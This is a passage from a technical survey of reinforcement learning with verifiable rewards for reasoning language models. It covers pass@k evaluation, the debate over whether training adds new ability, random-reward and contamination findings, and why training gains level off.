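The first three figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The two smallest are a poor guide to what the leading models needed, because Microsoft and Nvidia had first trained their models on reasoning written by other companies' models. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* reports reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* gives xAI's figure of ten times as much reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. Epoch AI puts the total cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. If about half of that went on reinforcement learning, xAI spent more than 200 times as much on it as DeepSeek did for R1. The figure for Composer 1.5, from February 2026, comes from the marketing company Digital Applied.

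The catch-up explanation has supported a correct prediction, which counts in its favour. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compared R1's $1 million with the tens of millions developers often spent on pretraining and concluded that much better results would come soon, as they did. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, likewise attributes the rapid gains to a start "from a very low base", and expects further increases of that kind to become impractical soon.

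But the best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, when progress should have slowed if catching up had been the main cause. Some developers may still have had room to catch up, and other things were also improving. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks. A small starting budget is therefore a good explanation for the rapid progress of late 2024 and 2025, but a weaker one for what followed.

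### Training on the kinds of problem that tests contain

DeepSeek trained R1 on problems much like those in its tests. Guo and colleagues used 26,000 maths problems, from regional contests up to international olympiads, each with a number, expression or equation as the answer. They added 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The tests included AIME, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond, whose science questions are also multiple-choice. The team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

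Tests of R1's intermediate versions show that one stage of reinforcement learning improved its maths much more than its ability to follow instructions or answer general requests. That stage added 15 points on AIME 2024 and raised R1's score on a Chinese maths olympiad from 58.0 to 73.9 percent. Its score for following instructions rose only from 71.7 to 72.0. On two tests where a language model judges replies to general requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

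Training problems and test problems both need an easy, reliable check, so they would probably look alike even if different people chose them independently. This match therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek designed its training around particular tests. Barber and Denain report that laboratories use the same kinds of environment for training and for benchmarking. Karpathy puts more weight on developers' choices. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", because models excel at what was in the training mix and struggle outside it.

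Some of the apparent progress may have come from fitting models too closely to one particular test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several small models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Most were not significantly better than that original model. Two showed modest gains, especially on AIME 2024, but the gains mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025, which suggests that those teams had fitted their models to the older exam. Only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the tests.

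Fitting of this kind is unlikely to explain much of the larger gains. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports, for example, that Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 percent on AIME 2024 but 46.3 percent on AIME 2025. Fitting could explain part of that gap, or the newer exam could be harder. Even the lower score is several times GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024.

Training for the test can also be sensible engineering if the test resembles real work. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same software its customers use, on tasks chosen to match their requests. It then tested the model on CursorBench, which is drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions. The typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two widely used public benchmarks. Cursor found that public benchmark scores often correlate only loosely with a model's usefulness. A model trained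 this way may improve quickly at the work its developer cares about, and public scores may understate or overstate that gain.

### How to tell the causes apart

OpenAI's models come close to an experiment that holds the base model fixed. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Epoch AI is more cautious and calls GPT-4o only the "likely predecessor" of o1. Even if SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-4o still had to be good enough to start from. The comparison also can't separate the effects of extra computation, better algorithms and better training tasks, since all three probably changed together.

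Computer use could test Patel's explanation. If developers get cheap and accurate copies of websites, and models then improve quickly without any new visual data in pretraining, the cost of repetition was probably the obstacle. Someone could measure the effect of matching by writing two sets of new problems that need the same skills, one in the usual contest format and one in an unfamiliar format. If a model does well only on the first set, its skills are narrower than one would infer from its scores. Developers that already spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining provide the best test of the catch-up explanation. If their models keep improving as fast as before on new tests, the small starting budget can't have been the main cause.

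Even with all this evidence, it might make little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the progress, because some of their effects multiply. In the puzzle experiments, the number of successful groups depended on how often the base model succeeded and how many groups the budget allowed. When success is rare, doubling either one roughly doubles the number of successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that raising the expected number of successful groups from 10 to 80 raised the chance of learning from one in ten to nine in ten. If large models behave at all similarly, steady improvement in pretraining and steady growth in budgets could together have produced what looked like a sudden acceleration.

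## Does the training add new ability or make existing ability more reliable?

Training may have taught R1-Zero to solve competition problems that its base model couldn't solve at all. Or perhaps the base model could already solve most of them occasionally, and training made it succeed nearly every time. If training only improves reliability, what a model learned in pretraining limits what RLVR can achieve. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers also give both models many attempts at each problem and compare the results.

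### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate

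pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting 2/10 into the simpler formula as an estimate of p would give 0.67, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

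The choice of k can reverse a comparison. Imagine a test with two problems, A and B, and these success rates:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than four times as accurate as the base model. With seven or more, the base model is ahead, because given enough attempts it will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can never solve B. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a single answer, and the base model for someone with a perfect checker and enough computation for 50 attempts.

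### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that real models often behave like the ones in this example. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, with versions of the same models trained by GRPO. On six maths tests the trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of Minerva, a test that includes many physics questions, than its trained version did. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images.

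Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it at several points. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
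| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, accuracy on new problems had more than doubled and pass@256 had hardly changed, as we would expect if training only made existing ability more reliable. The next 300 steps raised accuracy on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

The lists of solved problems also suggest that training adds little new ability. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

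Yue and colleagues argue that training rarely finds unfamiliar methods that work because a language model could write an enormous number of texts, and during training it can only try those that pretraining makes reasonably likely. Training also makes outputs less varied, but this explains only part of why the trained model does worse than the base model at large k, when each gets many attempts per problem. It still did worse when the team sampled it more randomly, so that its outputs were as varied as the base model's.

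They also claim that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions, but the evidence for this is thinner because they measured it on only two AIME problems. Their distillation result is a better argument. A model trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored well above its base model at every k they tested, so pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

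An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. A base model that guesses better than chance could get a high pass@1024 even if it could solve few of the problems.

To check whether the base model was only guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six AIME problems (they left out a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model had one for four of six. So the base model wasn't only guessing, but six problems is a very small sample.

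In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude lucky guesses on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Reading thousands of solutions by hand was impractical, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model the *DAPO* team trained from it.

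When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and on AMC 2023, where the base model could reach correct solutions given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the *DAPO* training problems all had whole-number answers, unlike Minerva's.

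Wen and colleagues attribute the improvement to GRPO's comparison of rollouts, which on average favours sound reasoning even when only the answer is checked. That explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, even if the base model was already capable of all of it.

The judge is the weak point of the maths result. Wen and colleagues inspected cases where the judge had rejected the reasoning behind every correct answer to a problem, and they agreed with the rejections. That check doesn't measure how often the judge accepted flawed reasoning from the trained model, whose long, careful style might look convincing. In a fairer test, people would grade a random sample of solutions from the base and trained models without knowing which model wrote each one.

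Their programming results don't need a judge, since a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it was trained from on most of six versions of the LiveCodeBench programming test. That starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, but Yue and colleagues found no lasting lead when they tested a coding model with the same kind of starting point, so the training recipe probably matters.

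### Longer training, and problems the base model never solves

*ProRL* (2025) is the best-known attempt to get past the base model's limits with more training. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tu, Wu and colleagues describe it as prolonged training with a drift penalty and periodic resets. According to their summary, the trained model found solutions that sampling from the base model didn't reach, and it improved most where the base model had struggled.

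This is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which more training lowered pass@256. But the two recipes differ in more than length, and a small drift penalty alone doesn't explain the different results, because when Yue and colleagues added one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably.

Newer experiments focus on problems that the starting model failed every time, and their results are mixed. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) uses physics questions that contain a trap, a change of conditions that makes a familiar formula wrong. Reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash on these questions. But the model rarely learned to handle a type of trap that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and neither more training nor a different reward changed this. A model three times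 the size struggled with mostly the same traps.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. Before training, the model failed these problems when it always chose the most likely next token, but with ordinary random sampling it got them right 23.5 percent of the time and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A problem that changes from wrong to right in a standard evaluation may therefore have already been fairly easy for the base model.

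The best evidence that training adds new ability comes from tasks further from school mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications, which are conditions that a program's output must meet. With up to 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the model solved 33 only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The trained model also solved more with 8 attempts than the starting model did with 256. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 attempts in an artificial setting. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, whereas the trained model reliably solved problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts. These problems require shortcuts, and an invalid shortcut can also earn the reward, so correct answers alone don't show that the model found a valid new method.

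Some studies use too few problems or attempts to give strong evidence. *What Broke & Why* reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent, and concludes that the base model can solve more. The test had 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for information, found that the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. That is a large gain, but base models often need far more than 16 attempts to catch up.

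Even zero successes in 64 attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves it 1 percent of the time will fail all 64 attempts slightly more than half the time. A long training run makes many more attempts than that, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed in their puzzle experiments that with a larger budget, training can reinforce a behaviour that had looked absent.

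How much a model improves also depends on more than its success rate before training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its early training. Both solved 3.5 percent of a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. After identical reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent.

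A little outside help can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first tried ordinary RLVR on five models, and mean pass@256 fell by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds of a different procedure. In each round, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with GRPO. This raised mean pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The new solution methods presumably came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that RLVR can discover them alone, but it does suggest that a few examples are enough for RLVR to build on.

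### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to carry much information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained heavily on mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before this training.

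| Reward | When a response earns 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | The answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 gave similar improvements at different speeds. A probability of zero had no effect, as the formula predicts.

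Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models or lowered their scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains from random rewards shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the model gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from true ones. On AIME 2025, which contains only problems written after the model's training data ended, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

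This was a problem for the field because many RLVR papers had tested their methods mainly on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues re-tested two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both improved Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families. A new reward that raises a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 20 points may therefore be no better than a random one.

### Why would a coin flip help?

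Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's base models do much worse when questions are put in the official chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, which base models weren't trained to use. Without the template, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well as it did after RLVR, so much of the apparent improvement was adaptation to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that a trained model should at least score higher than its base model does with a good prompt.

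Shao and colleagues looked for a useful habit that training might amplify, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65 percent of its answers before training and over 90 percent after. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. But if every answer had contained code, with the same accuracy, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points. More frequent code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards, unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

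Random rewards push each token up as often as down, so it still isn't obvious why they would amplify any habit. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, attributes the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. When a probability passes a limit, the clipped formula pushes it back on average. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this token can never pass the upper limit and get pushed down, but it can still fall below 0.68 and get pushed up. Likely tokens therefore drift upwards, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

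Clipping has a real effect, but it may be too weak to explain why random rewards help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping took effect at most 0.2 percent of the time, and that random rewards still helped with clipping turned off. They conclude that clipping makes outputs more predictable but does not itself supply a useful signal.

Contamination is another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and correctly answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. A related Qwen model, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question about perfect powers of 2 exactly and then solved it. On a test released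 in 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems. These results are very hard to explain unless Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included MATH-500 problems.

To test whether contamination caused the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the trained model did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. These results fit the contamination account well, but long decimal arithmetic is also a different task from competition maths, so there may have been no useful habit for random rewards to amplify.

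*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of Qwen models for signs that random rewards make the models recall memorised answers. Its evidence is partly circular, because it counts a question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, since random rewards sometimes help where a leak is unlikely. Chen and colleagues saw gains in Llama models too. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model, arguing that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on others, which suggests that strength at the particular task matters more than general strength.

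Mao and colleagues tested the model-strength account by comparing two versions of OLMo-2, one from just before a stage of training on higher-quality, task-focused data and one from shortly after that stage began. Both then trained on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, so neither had fewer mistakes to reinforce. With rollouts written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The gain therefore depends on some property of the model being trained as well as on the quality of the answers it learns from.

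In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real, newly generated problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. They take this to mean that the prompt brings out mathematical behaviour, which lucky updates then strengthen.

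The average gains are better evidence of what random rewards do than these best runs. In the experiment with shared rollouts, one run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. Random updates can make a model much better or much worse, and picking the best of many runs requires checking them against the correct answers, which the random rewards did not use.

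The best-supported explanations for Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500 are memorised problems and an unfairly low starting score. The smaller and less reliable gains elsewhere seem to depend most on the state of the model before training, though nobody has fully explained how. Gupta and Joshi also consider the question open.

### Comparing models on equal terms

Researchers sometimes give the trained model more attempts than the base model, for example by comparing the trained model's pass@64 with the base model's pass@1. The difference in scores then reflects both the extra attempts and any improvement from training. Tu and colleagues argue that this or related problems, such as changed prompts or different versions of a test, affect many published gains. They re-tested well-known models under the same conditions, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. The table gives AIME 2024 scores in percent.

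| Model | Published | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| *ProRL* model, 1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| *DAPO* model, 32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Random variation can shift an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, so only the first three differences are clearly larger than noise. The published score of the best-known large run, *DAPO*, held up completely. The *ProRL* model scored higher than published on some other tests and lower on others. The table compares trained models with their own published scores, not with their base models, so it measures how unreliable the reporting was rather than how much of each gain was real.

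Tu and colleagues note that a score can also rise without new ability if the model declines to answer less often. On a set of factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5 to 10.0 percent. DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, 81 compared with 480, but its accuracy on the questions both attempted was higher, at 34.6 percent compared with 27.5.

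They propose a modest standard. A paper should give both models the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against k, repeat the evaluation at least three times, report unanswered questions and confidence, and include at least one test that the model can't have memorised. They think RLVR works, but they also think claims of better reasoning should stay provisional until papers meet these conditions.

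### What each side has established

Some of the disagreement is about what "new ability" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition, under which training expands ability only if the trained model solves some problem that the base model couldn't solve with unlimited attempts. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. No training could therefore meet this definition unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues accept this and use realistic numbers of attempts instead, so the answer depends on how many attempts count as realistic.

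If a model counts as able to solve a problem when it succeeds at least once in a few hundred attempts, the sceptics have a strong case about ordinary RLVR on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Most of the single-attempt gains in mathematics come from problems that the base model could already solve sometimes, and long training can leave the model unable to solve some of them. The sceptics have not shown that this holds for all RLVR. The *AuXSpec* results are hard to dismiss as better reliability in any useful sense, and the LiveCodeBench results suggest that a good training recipe can keep a model ahead of its base model in programming too.

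Neither side has much evidence about the strongest models, whose developers train them for far longer and don't publish pass@k for their base versions. Under a strict definition, an improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to nine in ten might count only as greater reliability. But for someone who can't check 10,000 answers, the model has in practice gained a new ability.

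## Why do the gains from training level off?

Yue and colleagues' model made most of its gain on new problems in the first third of its training. Gains eventually level off like this in most training runs. A verifier that accepts wrong answers can cause a plateau, but gains would shrink even with a perfect verifier, because the model learns less from a fixed set of problems as it improves.

### Groups that all pass or all fail

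GRPO learns only from mixed groups, those that contain both passes and failures. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of 8 is mixed is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The table gives this chance for three group sizes. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the policy solves 1 percent of the time is as likely to give a mixed group as one it solves 99 percent of the time.

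| Chance of solving the problem | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 100% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 12% |

Successful training moves problems down this table. A problem that the policy solves 50 percent of the time gives a useful group nearly every time, but once the policy solves it 99 percent of the time, only about one in 13 groups of 8 is still useful. That wastes computation but does little other harm, since the policy has almost mastered the problem. Useful groups are just as rare when the policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, and this does more harm because the policy still has nearly everything to learn about the problem.

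Sampling larger groups of rollouts per problem may not prevent a plateau if the total number of rollouts stays the same. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem with the same total and found almost no difference, though they add that differences might appear with much larger batches. This may be because group size doesn't change the expected number of successes. On problems that the policy solves 1 percent of the time, 3,200 rollouts produce about 32 successes, whether they come in 400 groups of 8 or 100 groups of 32. Nvidia, in a post on BroRL, a method that samples many more rollouts per problem, blames plateaus on "insufficient exploration" and reports that the method also doubled hardware throughput.

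### Problems that never start to teach

GRPO can't learn from problems that every rollout fails. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes from this that training makes a model more reliable on easier problems but doesn't enable it to solve harder ones than before. This doesn't strictly follow, because practice on other problems could help the model solve these, as it did when Prakash and Buvanesh added smaller maps to their training set.

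Training seems to have produced little carry-over of this kind in Olmo 3.1, an updated version of Olmo 3. Noukhovitch reported in September 2026 that the model improved greatly on easy problems, but most AIME problems it had failed in all 32 attempts at the start still had no successes at the end. Since 32 failures don't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, it may have been able to solve some of these from the beginning, which makes the lack of progress more striking.

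When the Allen Institute resumed Olmo 3's reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, the model's average score on AIME still rose by more than 5 points, according to mseri's summary, *AI2 Releases Olmo 3.1 with Enhanced Reasoning and Instruction-Following Capabilities*. Most of that gain probably came from problems the model could already solve some of the time.

A model may also fail to learn from problems it occasionally solves. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found that many hard problems remained unlearnable even when some rollouts were correct, and that existing optimisation and sampling techniques didn't fix this. Giving the model correct solutions from outside may therefore not work, though a teacher's solutions did help in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

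### Choosing problems by difficulty

Developers try to use their rollouts on problems the model can still learn from. One way is to filter the problems before training starts. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by one of the model's developers, describes how the team had the model attempt each programming problem 8 times. They dropped problems with 6 or more full passes but kept those with none, hoping the model would solve them later. Keeping them makes sense because a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of failing all 8 attempts.

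The difficulty of a problem changes during training, so sorting problems by difficulty only once goes out of date. Khatri and colleagues tracked each problem's pass rate and permanently removed any problem that reached 90 percent, reasoning that a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. They also left groups with zero advantage out of the average that determines the update. Such groups add nothing to the sum, but counting them reduces the contribution of the useful groups.

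In early comparisons, both changes raised the level at which performance seemed likely to flatten. When Khatri and colleagues later put the zero-advantage groups back into their finished recipe, the estimated ceiling changed by less than the margin of error. In a recipe that is already good, filtering out these groups probably saves computation without raising the ceiling much.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes a stricter filter. The system first samples 16 rollouts for a problem and keeps the problem only if between 5 and 80 percent of them pass. It then samples up to 128 and keeps the problem only if between 10 and 80 percent pass. A problem at either extreme usually takes 16 rollouts instead of 128. But a problem that the policy solves 1 percent of the time fails the first check 85 percent of the time and would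 almost never get the 13 passes it needs in the second. Such a problem can contribute to training only if practice on other problems first makes it easier, which mostly didn't happen with the hardest AIME problems in the Olmo run.

Filtering can't add problems to the set. Khatri and colleagues had about 53,000 maths problems, so extra computation meant repeating them. Microsoft AI enlarged its supply by rewriting problems. A third of the problems in its science and maths collection began as proofs and about a tenth as multiple-choice questions. The team converted most of these into open-ended questions and dropped those it couldn't convert.

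A program can also generate unlimited problems, as Wu and colleagues did with multi-step arithmetic. Adding steps is an easy way to make these problems harder as the policy improves. But such a generator produces one narrow type of problem, and Wu and colleagues used theirs to test random rewards, so we can't tell from their results whether an unlimited supply would prevent a plateau in general mathematics.

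### When outputs lose their variety

Even a good supply of problems is of less use if the policy always attacks them in the same way. Researchers measure the variety of its outputs by entropy, which for one position in the text is

H = −Σ π log π,

where π is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. If the policy gives "add" a probability of 0.6, "multiply" 0.3 and "divide" 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. If training changes these to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it falls to 0.11. A rapid drop towards zero, averaged over many positions, is called entropy collapse.

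Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw such collapses in every run where they did nothing to prevent them. They trained eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no drift penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had already made 76 percent of their eventual gain. Performance R followed entropy closely:

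R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are fitted constants. Entropy can't go below zero, so the formula implies a maximum score of b − a, which a developer could in principle estimate early in a run.

An update lowers entropy when it raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and raises entropy when it favours unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues found that likely tokens tended to have higher advantages throughout training, as one would expect from a model that is usually right when it is confident, so entropy kept falling. They proposed two methods that restrict the update for the tokens that contribute most to this fall. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for a widely used training library, these methods beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion. On AIME 2024, the larger model gained 15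 points over GRPO.

That success also suggests that the formula describes only runs in which nobody controls entropy. With a and b fixed, a model that keeps more entropy should score lower, but these models kept more and scored higher. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that entropy is a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks. Some of the fall in entropy may just reflect learning, since a model that has learned which step is right should be more certain about it.

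Still, a collapse that comes too early seems harmful. In preliminary experiments for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the developers added a term to the training objective that rewards entropy. The stronger of two settings prevented collapse better and gave better test results. Sampling rollouts more randomly only delays the collapse, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

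Microsoft AI found that adjusting GRPO's upper clipping limit worked better than using a term like Skywork's. Its system measures entropy after every step, then raises the limit if entropy is below a target of 0.3 and lowers it if entropy is above. A higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. The limit can range from 2.5 to 5 times a token's old probability, whereas DAPO fixes it at 1.28 times.

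Token entropy doesn't directly measure whether a model tries different methods. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics. The researchers collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while all 16 responses from the trained model used binary search. When all the rollouts in a group take the same approach, they are more likely to all pass or all fail, so a loss of variety can also make mixed groups rarer.

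The loss was partial, though. About 13 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Because 16 is a small sample, the original model may also use many of these strategies, but rarely.

### How much another doubling buys

Khatri and colleagues put numbers on the levelling off. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on training runs, and measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems as each run progressed. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

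R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of computation at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, and it predicted the second half closely. With that value of B, the run makes 50 percent of its total gain by M, 76 percent by twice M, 91 percent by four times M and 97 percent by eight times M. A fourth doubling would add about 2 percent of the total.

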